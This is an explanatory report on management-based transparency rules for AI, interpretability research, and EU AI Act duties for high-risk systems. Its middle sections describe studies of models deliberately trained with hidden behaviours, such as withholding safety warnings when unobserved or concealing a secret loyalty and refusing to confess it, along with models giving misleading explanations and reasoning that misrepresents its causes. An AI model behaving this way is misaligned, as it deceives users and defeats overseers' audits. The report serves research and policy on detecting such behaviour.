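# Management-based transparency obligations in AI law and frontier safety frameworks

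## What is a management-based rule?

A management-based rule requires a firm to plan, run and document its own process for controlling a risk. The rule does not prescribe a technology or a result, so the firm chooses its own controls. Regulators have long used such rules for food processing, chemical plants, mines and railways, and legislators now use them for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the most capable models mostly require developers to assess severe risks, write down how they will limit them, and publish part of what they have written. The duty to publish makes these rules transparency obligations too.

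The AI laws rarely specify what developers must learn about their models' internal workings. A developer can therefore comply with either a serious research programme or a well-written document, and outsiders may struggle to tell which they are seeing. Distinguishing the two requires some terms, first for describing rules and then for describing models.

### Planning, acting and output

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. A firm plans, acts, and produces outputs. These outputs include goods for sale, but also harms to workers, customers and neighbours, such as pollution, accidents and food poisoning. Every safety rule ultimately aims to reduce the harmful outputs, but a regulator can intervene earlier, when the firm plans or acts.

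A management-based rule regulates a firm's planning. The firm must produce a plan that meets general criteria, which usually cover the hazards, the actions to address them, monitoring, staff training and a way to check whether the plan works. A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", regulates the firm's actions by specifying the equipment or steps it must use. A performance-based rule regulates the output by setting a limit, on a pollutant for example, and leaves the method to the firm.

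American meat plants have worked under a management-based rule since the late 1990s. A plant must list what could contaminate the food at each stage of processing, find the points where it can control each danger, and set a limit at each one. It must then monitor those points, write down what it will do when a reading breaches a limit, and keep records. The plant itself chooses the points, limits and procedures. Department of Agriculture inspectors do not approve the plan beforehand, but they have the right to read it and the records behind it. The department also tests meat for Salmonella and E. coli against fixed standards, so the regime combines management-based and performance-based rules, as real regimes often do.

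Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator should choose between the types of rule based on how hard it is to find a method that suits every firm and how hard it is to measure results. Where firms run similar plants with stable technology, a regulator can study the matter once and prescribe a method. Where firms differ widely or change quickly, any single method will be wrong for many of them. Some results, such as emissions from a chimney, can be measured with a meter, but no meter exists for the small chance of an explosion some time in the next thirty years.

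When firms differ and results are hard to measure, prescriptive and performance-based rules both work badly. The case for management-based rules is therefore partly an argument by elimination. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the conditions that stop a regulator from prescribing a method or measuring a result also make it hard for the regulator to judge what good management is. Coglianese and Crum (2025) nonetheless argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is varied and changeable enough to make management-based rules the right approach.

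Some regulators call management-based rules "performance-based" because they leave technical choices to the firm. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) therefore sets these labels aside and classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they address one cause of harm or the whole problem. "Install this type of valve" requires a means for one cause. A limit on sulphur dioxide requires an end for one cause. A management-based rule, such as "Establish a safety management programme", requires a means for the whole problem. A general duty, such as the duty to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards, requires an end for the whole problem.

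A management-based rule requires the firm to do particular things, namely to analyse, write and review, though the word "flexible" tends to obscure this. It does not require the firm to show that risk has fallen, as The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) points out. Writers on AI policy sometimes use a coarser division. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates "substantive" rules on what developers may do from "process" rules on how they do it. It counts nutrition labels as process rules, so its "process" category covers bare disclosure as well as management.

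### What it means to look inside a model

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. When a user types a sentence, the model combines the weights with the text to compute more numbers, called activations, layer by layer until it produces a word. The weights and activations together are the model internals. If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France, the question is the input, "Paris" is the output, and the activations are the numbers the model computes in between.

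Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with only observing a model's outputs. The paper describes early work in which researchers inspected single neurons in older text-processing networks and found some that tracked quotation marks and others that tracked brackets, though nobody had programmed them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same word for a property, the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings. Anyone drafting a rule needs to choose between the two senses, because a firm can carry out interpretability research for a year without people understanding its model any better.

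Explainability means giving a user or an affected person reasons for an output. *Transparent AI* (2025) distinguishes how a model functions internally from why it made a particular decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. The bank may have learned this by changing the income figure on the form and seeing the decision flip, without examining the model's internals. A duty to explain decisions is therefore not a duty to study internals, although the two are easy to confuse in a statute.

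White-box access is access to a model's weights, activations or gradients (a gradient measures how much a result would change if a given number in the model changed slightly). An auditor with black-box access can ask a model whether it is concealing something and read the reply, while one with white-box access can also record the activations as the model replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, as white-box access, but puts training data and internal documents in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and training pipeline as part of white-box access. A law that granted auditors "white-box access" without defining it would leave unclear whether that included the training data.

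### One rule, written three ways

Suppose a legislature is worried about hidden behaviours in AI models, which appear only in circumstances that testers do not think to try. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a small example in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their model warned users of obvious dangers, except when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The legislature wants developers to study model internals to catch such behaviours, and it can write the rule in three ways.

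The prescriptive version might read: *before release, the developer shall apply a sparse autoencoder to the model.* A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activations down into simpler features, many of which people can name. An inspector can easily check whether the developer ran the tool on the version it released and kept the results on file.

A firm can also comply fully and learn nothing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an automated investigator various tools for finding hidden behaviours, and sparse autoencoders helped it little on any type of model. Barez and colleagues list several known faults in the method, including that the features can change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. They also survey many alternatives. A legislature choosing a method to require in 2024, when sparse autoencoders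 had just begun to work on models with billions of weights, could easily have chosen them.

The performance-based version might read: *the developer's audit shall detect at least half of the hidden behaviours in a test set.* To check this, the inspector needs a planted-behaviour test, such as *AuditBench*, in which investigators search models for hidden behaviours that others have deliberately trained into them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. The investigator, a language model, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. Under this version of the rule, a firm whose audit detects fewer than half of the behaviours fails, however hard it tried.

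A firm could pass without studying any of its model's internals. The three best tools in *AuditBench*, all above 50%, used only inputs and outputs; they had a helper model write many varied prompts for the target. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group that was comparatively easy to audit. But a developer aiming for the 50% line would have had no reason to choose them.

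The choice of test models affects the pass rate at least as much as the choice of tool, so whoever chooses the models largely determines the result. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models. Its advantage over plain chat mostly disappeared on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. The pass rate covers only planted behaviours. Nobody knows how many unplanted ones a commercial model has, so nobody can say what share of them an audit found.

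Kane and colleagues' results suggest, by contrast, that access to a model's internals helps, at least for small models. Ten prompting techniques failed to separate their five models with hidden behaviours from five harmless counterparts. Further training on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour, with only 5% of the parameters free to change, separated all five pairs, because the models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. The method requires the auditor to suspect the right behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with others in a realistic audit. It is also debatable whether the method counts as interpretability, since it alters weights without explaining them. An attraction of a performance-based rule is that this question wouldn't matter, because the rule would specify the required result and not the method.

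The management-based version might read: *the developer shall write, follow and publish a plan for studying the model's internals, and shall review the plan every year.* The inspector first checks that the plan states which risks it covers, which methods staff will use, what finding would hold up a release, and who decides. Then the inspector picks an entry and asks for the dated results and the name of the person who acted on them. A firm fails if it has no plan, leaves out a required element, skips a step it promised, or publishes a plan other than the one its staff work from. It can comply even if its studies find nothing or its plan promises very little.

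### Having a plan, following it, publishing it, having it checked

The management-based version combines several duties that a law can impose separately. For example, a Massachusetts statute requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it. Firms need not carry out the plan. They need not publish it either, since the law treats plans as proprietary. The meat rule, by contrast, requires plants to follow their plans.

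Why would anyone require a plan and then let the firm ignore it? Coglianese and Lazer answer with a small model. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's net gain from carrying the plan out, which it learns only after planning. E(M) is the gain it expects beforehand. Left alone, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries the plan out if M turns out to be above zero. Three cases call for a rule:

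- **E(M) < C and M > 0.** Planning looks too expensive, but its results would pay. A duty to plan is enough, because self-interest does the rest. The Massachusetts law rests on this bet.
- **E(M) > C and M < 0.** The firm plans unprompted and then finds that acting on the plan would cost it money. The law has to compel it to follow through.
- **E(M) < C and M < 0.** Neither step pays, and the law has to compel both. Coglianese and Lazer think this the most common case.

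Compulsion here means an expected penalty P, the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator notices a violation. The firm follows its plan as long as doing so costs less than P.

A duty to follow the plan can discourage a firm from looking for improvements, as Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with figures. Suppose a study has a one-in-ten chance of saving the firm $1 million and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected value to the firm, E(M), is $100,000, and the firm will pay up to that much for it. Now suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the study uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not do the study. Research on model internals seems to fit this pattern well, since it may give a developer a reason to delay a release. A law that punished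 departures from a voluntary plan but required nothing of the plan itself would reward developers for planning to study very little. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to follow a plan needs to come with at least some planning requirements, if only to make the firm's planning visible.

The wording of a duty to plan affects how much it demands. The Massachusetts regulations require "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists what a plant's operating procedures must address, including first start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. Inspectors have little to enforce when the criteria are vague, but very detailed criteria take away the freedom for firms that justified a management-based rule.

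Some management-based rules have required firms to disclose their plans and audit results, as Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. People other than the regulator can then compare firms' plans and complain about any that lack detail. To check whether a firm follows its plan, they also need information about its conduct, which a published plan does not provide.

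Regimes differ in who checks a firm's plan and when. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States reviews them later, during inspections. Some regimes use private auditors, who have some reason to be lenient because the firm chooses and pays them. An auditor may check whether the plan meets the legal criteria, or whether the firm's records and daily practice match the plan. A certificate from the first kind of audit is evidence that the firm has an adequate plan, but not that it follows the plan.

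## Why regulate the process of studying a model rather than the result?

People who defend process duties for AI usually give two reasons. AI systems differ too much for one rule to fit them all, and nobody can yet measure whether a study of a model's internals has succeeded. The second reason matters more for interpretability and, unlike the first, could stop being true within a few years.

### The argument from variety

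Coglianese and Crum observe that a rule applies to a whole class of products. A regulator who writes one assumes that the class is fairly stable and that its products cause a known set of problems for reasons the regulator roughly understands. AI fits these assumptions badly. People use it to screen for cancer, recommend films and steer cars. Two networks built for the same job can differ in their layer arrangement, training settings and data, and a change to any of these can greatly affect the results. Firms also keep changing their systems.

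A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it targets, or even hinder efforts to prevent it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as an input. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban may keep the developer from finding out. They think uniform performance tests would also be hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the harmful outputs can be too many, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They make exceptions for narrow matters. An AI braking system can take the same test as any other brakes, and a law might require a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

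Their article mentions interpretability research only briefly, as a way to give people the information they need to oversee a model, but its discussion of another technique suggests how a rule might handle interpretability. Developers of medical-imaging models can train them on records of where radiologists look, so that a model does not learn to diagnose from the timestamp in the corner of an X-ray. A management-based rule would require firms to consider this technique and explain whether and how to use it, but would not require them to adopt it. By analogy, a developer would have to consider studying its model's internals and give reasons for its decision, but it could decide against studying them and still comply.

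The variety of AI systems is a good reason not to write a single test for all of them, but it is a weaker reason not to write one for the few models at the frontier. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers. Their chatbots have many uses, but all are built on language models, and researchers routinely run the same interpretability tools on models from different companies. If a regulator still cannot prescribe a method or a result for these models, the problem must be with the methods and measures themselves.

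### Disclosure instead of a mandate

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made that case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted interpretability to become an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing whether a model tends to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to trick it. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to remain ignorant of how very powerful systems work. But he opposed a law requiring such scans, at least for the time being, because it was unclear what companies should be required to do.

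Amodei proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another and outsiders could see who was behaving more responsibly, which he hoped would start a "race to the top". This works only if readers can tell good practice from bad and companies care about looking worse than their rivals. Anthropic could also expect to do well in the comparison. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the company was "doubling down" on interpretability and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it.

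The same view appeared that spring in an argument about the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. In a LessWrong post, *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, Hernandez (2025) called for more input from interpretability researchers. She complained in the comments that the third draft did not mention interpretability. A user called Ariel_ replied that "prescribing interpretability isn't something the code can do" and said the Code mentions evaluations mainly because the Act does. Ariel_ added that the Code probably shouldn't prescribe interpretability anyway, since the techniques were not yet good enough to make mandatory.

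The remark is the opinion of a well-informed participant. In *All of Ariel_'s Comments + Replies*, Ariel_ mentions training as a mechanical engineer, work on a surgical robot and a project that became the AI Standards Lab. These details match Ariel Gil, who co-founded the Lab in 2023 and whose website describes it as a key contributor to the final Code. The Lab has some standing in the field because one of its experts co-wrote the current version of Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), *Standard Setting*, a guide to the technical standards under the Act. But Gil claims no official role in drafting the Code, so the legal half of the remark carries no special authority. The technical half can be checked against research.

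### Nobody agrees on what success looks like

A legislature could set a result standard for the danger itself or for the developer's understanding of its model, but neither has an accepted measure. Khan, who reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law clause by clause, finds no agreed way to measure loss of control (when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system) or AI's progress in improving itself. OpenAI proposes that a federal agency develop the methods later, together with the firms it will measure. Until then, Khan points out, a duty to monitor these things cannot bind anyone.

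Understanding is no easier to measure. The true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026, *Would this change your answer?*), so researchers cannot simply check an explanation against them. They instead ask whether the explanation accounts for the model's activations, whether its labels make sense to people, or whether it helps predict what the model will do.

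Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the first two substitutes. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation x as a sum of a few features. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, researchers commonly score the match by

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over many examples. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no better than guessing the average activation every time. A high score is supposed to show that the autoencoder has found the features the model really uses. In a real model nobody knows what those are, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 features of their own, with about 20 active at a time. They could then count how many the autoencoder found.

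The researchers tested four designs. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good, yet one of these three had found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in practice. All four designs now reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. An auditor using these designs could therefore miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, because it probably depends on features that are seldom active.

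If a legislature in 2025 had set a result standard requiring an explained variance of at least 0.70, all four designs would have passed the harder test, including the three that missed more than 90% of the features. Developers would also have had a legal reason to keep raising explained variance, even though it was the wrong measure.

Labels are also a poor guide, because a feature with a sensible label may owe very little to what the autoencoder learned about the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with versions in which a key part was fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values. The ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 on an automated test of how interpretable their features were, and the partly random ones scored 0.87. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.72 and 0.73 respectively.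 The rest of each partly random autoencoder could still learn, and one version let the random part shift a little, so these versions were not pure noise.

Repeating the training does not settle the matter either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of the features reappear. It also cites a comparison of probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. Probes based on sparse autoencoders did worse than plain logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, when data were scarce, labels contained errors or the test data differed from the training data. This is evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against probes.

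### Explanations that do not predict

Prediction is the most demanding of the three substitutes, and Karvonen and colleagues built their study around it. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour. In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when the code gives 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts after the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, which showed that the original names had caused it.

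Thousands of such experiments gave the researchers a test with known answers. They gave a second AI system, the predictor, a conversation with a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. An edit counted as a real cause if it had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it had moved it by 15 or less. Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a system that describes activations in plain language, or a system that answers questions about them.

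None of the three tools helped. This result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings. The predictors used the tools, but while a tool sometimes revealed a useful association, at other times it missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, which makes an explanation look relevant, but they hardly ever connected the two. An AI judge found an explicit statement of cause in the plain-language descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

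Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to follow than activations, but it doesn't always reveal why a model behaved as it did. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their investigation on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the written steps, including cases where the steps misrepresented what had driven the answer. Training may help, though an earlier method gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint and only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues got broader gains by training models on the results of their experiments. The models became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, even on prompts from a new source and on planted hints, which they had not practised on. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words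 gave mixed results.

### Where looking inside has helped

Some of the positive results are striking. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a label, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed as a result. They have also traced short chains of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is about 3% of them.

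Anthropic also tried the methods on a problem closer to an auditor's. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In the larger test by Sheshadri and colleagues, such tools helped modestly, but not with models that had learned their behaviours from example conversations.

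*Pando*, another benchmark from 2026, may explain part of this pattern. Its researchers trained a known decision rule into a language model and varied whether the model explained its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. *Pando* reports that when the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any method that looked inside it. Gradient-based methods helped when the explanations were missing or false. Regulators care most about these cases, because they would not need to scan a model that honestly reported its own flaws.

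This also limits what the null result from Karvonen and colleagues can show. Nobody had trained their models to conceal anything, and the predictor without tools could already read the whole conversation. They also barred tools that alter activations, because these could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their study therefore leaves open whether looking inside helps against a deceptive model. It does show that success with planted flaws may not carry over to behaviour that arises by itself, which is what a law would mainly be concerned with. Amodei's essay set Anthropic a goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Going by these studies, the field is still well short of that goal, and a mandate to use any one of these tools would be hard to defend.

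### The case for regulating outcomes

None of this proves that a process duty is the right alternative. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the outcomes and leave the methods to a new industry of licensed private regulators. For example, a government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a "reasonably low" rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm, which would have to show the government that its services achieve the outcome to get its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among these firms to produce better tools for checking AI systems than a public agency would build.

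Their objection to the existing approaches is partly democratic. They want elected governments to decide how much risk is worth accepting in return for a useful product. A process duty can leave that decision to the developer, who writes the plan and defines acceptable risk in it. This objection holds even if nobody can measure the risk precisely, because a legislature can still say what kind of harm it will not accept and who has to be convinced.

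The measurement problem also arises in this market. If a private regulator applied for a licence to check language models for hidden aims, the government would need to know how many it had missed, and planted-behaviour tests can supply that number only for planted aims. For a hiring system, the government could look at who got the jobs. Companies would also be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government rules to protect the integrity of the market, and they accept that their model will not suit every case. It suits fraud and road accidents, which happen often enough to count, much better than rare catastrophes.

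A second objection is that process duties remove the pressure to solve the measurement problem. If a developer can comply by describing its studies, it has no legal reason to find out whether the studies work. The regulator receives documents every year, and the legislature can say it has acted. Hernandez worried that vague duties under the Code could lead to "performative" compliance. Another LessWrong post, *Scaling AI Regulation*, criticizes the EU for passing up a chance to influence safety research and instead telling companies to prove compliance, without meaningful guidance on what technical standard would be adequate.

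Amodei, by contrast, expected disclosure to produce evidence that would lead to better-aimed laws. In June 2026 he said it was time for those laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and he named regulatory markets as one way to organise the testing. Axios reported the change on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But his main evidence was the hacking ability of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and he did not point to anything the new transparency laws had revealed.

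*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), the proposal that accompanied the essay, does not solve the problem of measuring understanding either. It would require tests for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, but it creates no specific duty to study model internals. An independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a view on whether its conclusions are sound. The agency could then seek to stop further releases if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. This gives the developer's risk assessment more weight, but the finding still rests on expert judgement rather than an agreed measurement.

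The record so far does not show that process duties have slowed the search for measures. Korznikov, Karvonen, Sheshadri and their colleagues all published their tests in 2026, and some of them work at Anthropic. It is just as hard to show that the disclosure laws encouraged this work, since academic and commercial interest may have been enough to keep it going. Legislators also did not choose process duties purely on their merits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

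Fixed requirements also have drawbacks. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary policy, Amodei reports that unimportant requirements can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can revise its own policy fairly easily, but a legislature would find it much harder to repeal a bad benchmark.

A process duty could answer the objection about pressure without setting a pass mark. It could require developers to compare their interpretability methods with a simpler alternative, such as questioning the model or using a partly random autoencoder, and to publish the result even when the simpler method performs better. Korznikov and Karvonen and their colleagues got most of their findings from such comparisons. A developer that reported only "we applied sparse autoencoders before release" would not satisfy this rule.

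## What does the EU require of high-risk AI systems?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the firm that develops the system and markets it under its own name, to assess risks, run tests, compile a technical file and operate a quality management system. It does not require anyone to study the model's internals. A few provisions concern how the model works, but a provider can satisfy each by describing the design or by testing inputs and outputs.

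Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on how large or opaque its model is. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, biometric identification and parts of law enforcement. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component in such a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. A program that screens CVs is therefore high-risk, while the language model it uses comes under separate rules for general-purpose models.

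### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Providers do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

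A provider that has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could go on selling it for years without compiling the file that the Act describes. AI firms update their products often, so how long they can rely on this exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

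### Risk management and testing

Under Article 9, on risk management, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must repeat these steps throughout the system's life. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act sets no level, so the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable.

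Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before it goes on sale, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. The provider needs test results, so it cannot comply by writing that it expects the system to work. But it also chooses the metrics and thresholds, so this is a performance-based rule for which the provider writes its own standard. Article 15 adds that accuracy and robustness must be "appropriate", also without setting a number.

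Article 9 does not mention model internals, and the words "reasonably foreseeable" probably do not create a duty to examine them at present. If a behaviour could be found only by studying activations, a provider can fairly reply that the available tools are unreliable, and the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues would support that reply. But Article 8 ties all these requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art. If interpretability tools became dependable and common, an authority could argue, without any change to the Act, that a competent provider would have used them. The Act does not specify how widely experts must accept a method before it becomes part of the state of the art.

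### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to compile technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The file has to "demonstrate" that the system complies, and must give authorities what they need to assess it "in a clear and comprehensive form", in words that the Digital Omnibus restates. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Four of its entries bear on how the model works:

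- **The "general logic" of the system and its algorithms.** A few sentences on what goes in, what kind of model processes it and what comes out would probably do. The provider can write them from its design documents.
- **The main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters.** A provider can give the training objective and the factors it intended the system to consider.
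- **The architecture.** A diagram of how the software components feed into one another answers this, even if one of the boxes is a language model that nobody can explain.
- **The measures needed to help users interpret outputs.** The provider must assess what is needed, which might lead it to an interpretability tool, but a plain guide to the scores could also be enough.

The word "parameters" can be read in two ways here. Machine-learning engineers use it for a model's weights, but in ordinary engineering it can also mean the variables a designer chooses to take into account, such as years of experience. The second reading fits better because the word appears in a list of design specifications. Under the first reading, providers of large models would have to state the relevance of billions of weights one by one, which none of them could do.

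These entries require the provider to describe what it built, which it can do accurately even if it knows little about what the model learned. The file's entries on testing are harder to complete without running tests. Annex IV requires the provider to describe its test procedures and data, report metrics for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A signed report is evidence that a test took place, but it doesn't establish that the test was good.

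Under the Digital Omnibus, small and medium-sized enterprises and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may fill in a simplified form that the Commission will design.

### Information for the people who use the system

Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, so the instructions for use must describe any technical capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. They must also state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect.

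For a hiring tool, the provider might explain in the instructions that a score above 80 means a close match, and that the program highlights the phrases in a CV that contributed most to the score. The phrase "where applicable" appears to let a provider whose tool has no highlighting feature leave out the second explanation, but the provider must still make the output interpretable in some other way.

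Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, which the Annex IV entries on design do not. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to requiring that an explanation be true, but a provider can weaken the requirement through careful drafting. A provider that writes "The highlighted phrases caused the score" makes a claim about the model that may be false. It could instead write "The program highlights phrases using a standard attribution method", which is correct whether or not the method works. Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to test whether removing a highlighted phrase would change the score.

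Article 14, on human oversight, adds that the people supervising the system should be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. It doesn't require the provider to develop such tools when none exist, or to prove that existing ones are accurate.

### The quality management system and EN 18286

Article 17 requires a documented quality management system covering thirteen points. The European standard EN 18286:2026 turns these points into practical requirements. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that wrote it, call it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS matched the October 2025 consultation draft to the thirteen points. The table pairs each point with the evidence the draft called for, but the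 final text numbers its clauses differently.

| Article 17(1) | What the system must cover | Evidence under the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Strategy for complying with the law, including when the system changes | A written strategy and a procedure for controlling changes |
| (b) | Design and its verification | Legal requirements turned into checkable system requirements, with approval before sale |
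| (c) | Development and quality control | Verification plans with acceptance criteria, repeatable conditions and written results |
| (d) | Testing and validation | Validation results from before the sale, and again after smaller changes |
| (e) | Technical specifications | A list of the standards used, reasons for any alternatives, and known gaps |
| (f) | Data management | Procedures from collecting the data to archiving or destroying it |
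| (g) | Risk management under Article 9 | A risk file for each system |
| (h) | Monitoring after sale | A monitoring plan with thresholds that trigger corrective action |
| (i) | Reporting serious incidents | Investigation files, with reports due within 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm |
| (j) | Communication with authorities and others | Procedures for answering requests and reporting failures to comply |
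| (k) | Record-keeping | Traceable documents under version control, written for auditors |
| (l) | Resources and suppliers | Training records and supplier evaluations |
| (m) | Accountability | Named people with defined responsibilities |

CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) covered every point of Article 17 and demanded more than policies. An auditor could check whether the acceptance criteria predated the test results, and could repeat a test under the recorded conditions to see whether it gave the same result. But the provider still chose the criteria. The draft also explained "quality" as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. If those requirements demand no knowledge of a system's internals, the system can have high quality in this sense without anyone having that knowledge.

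A provider reporting an incident might not be able to explain why its model behaved as it did. CMS notes that the draft called for written root-cause analyses after serious incidents. Suppose a hiring tool rejects hundreds of nurses who trained abroad. The provider may find that foreign place names lower the score, retrain the model and confirm that the problem has gone. An auditor would probably accept that as a root cause, although it does not explain why the model learned to score those names lower or whether the same pattern remains elsewhere.

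CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities initially assume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. They can still ask questions and rebut the presumption, but the burden of proof shifts in the provider's favour.

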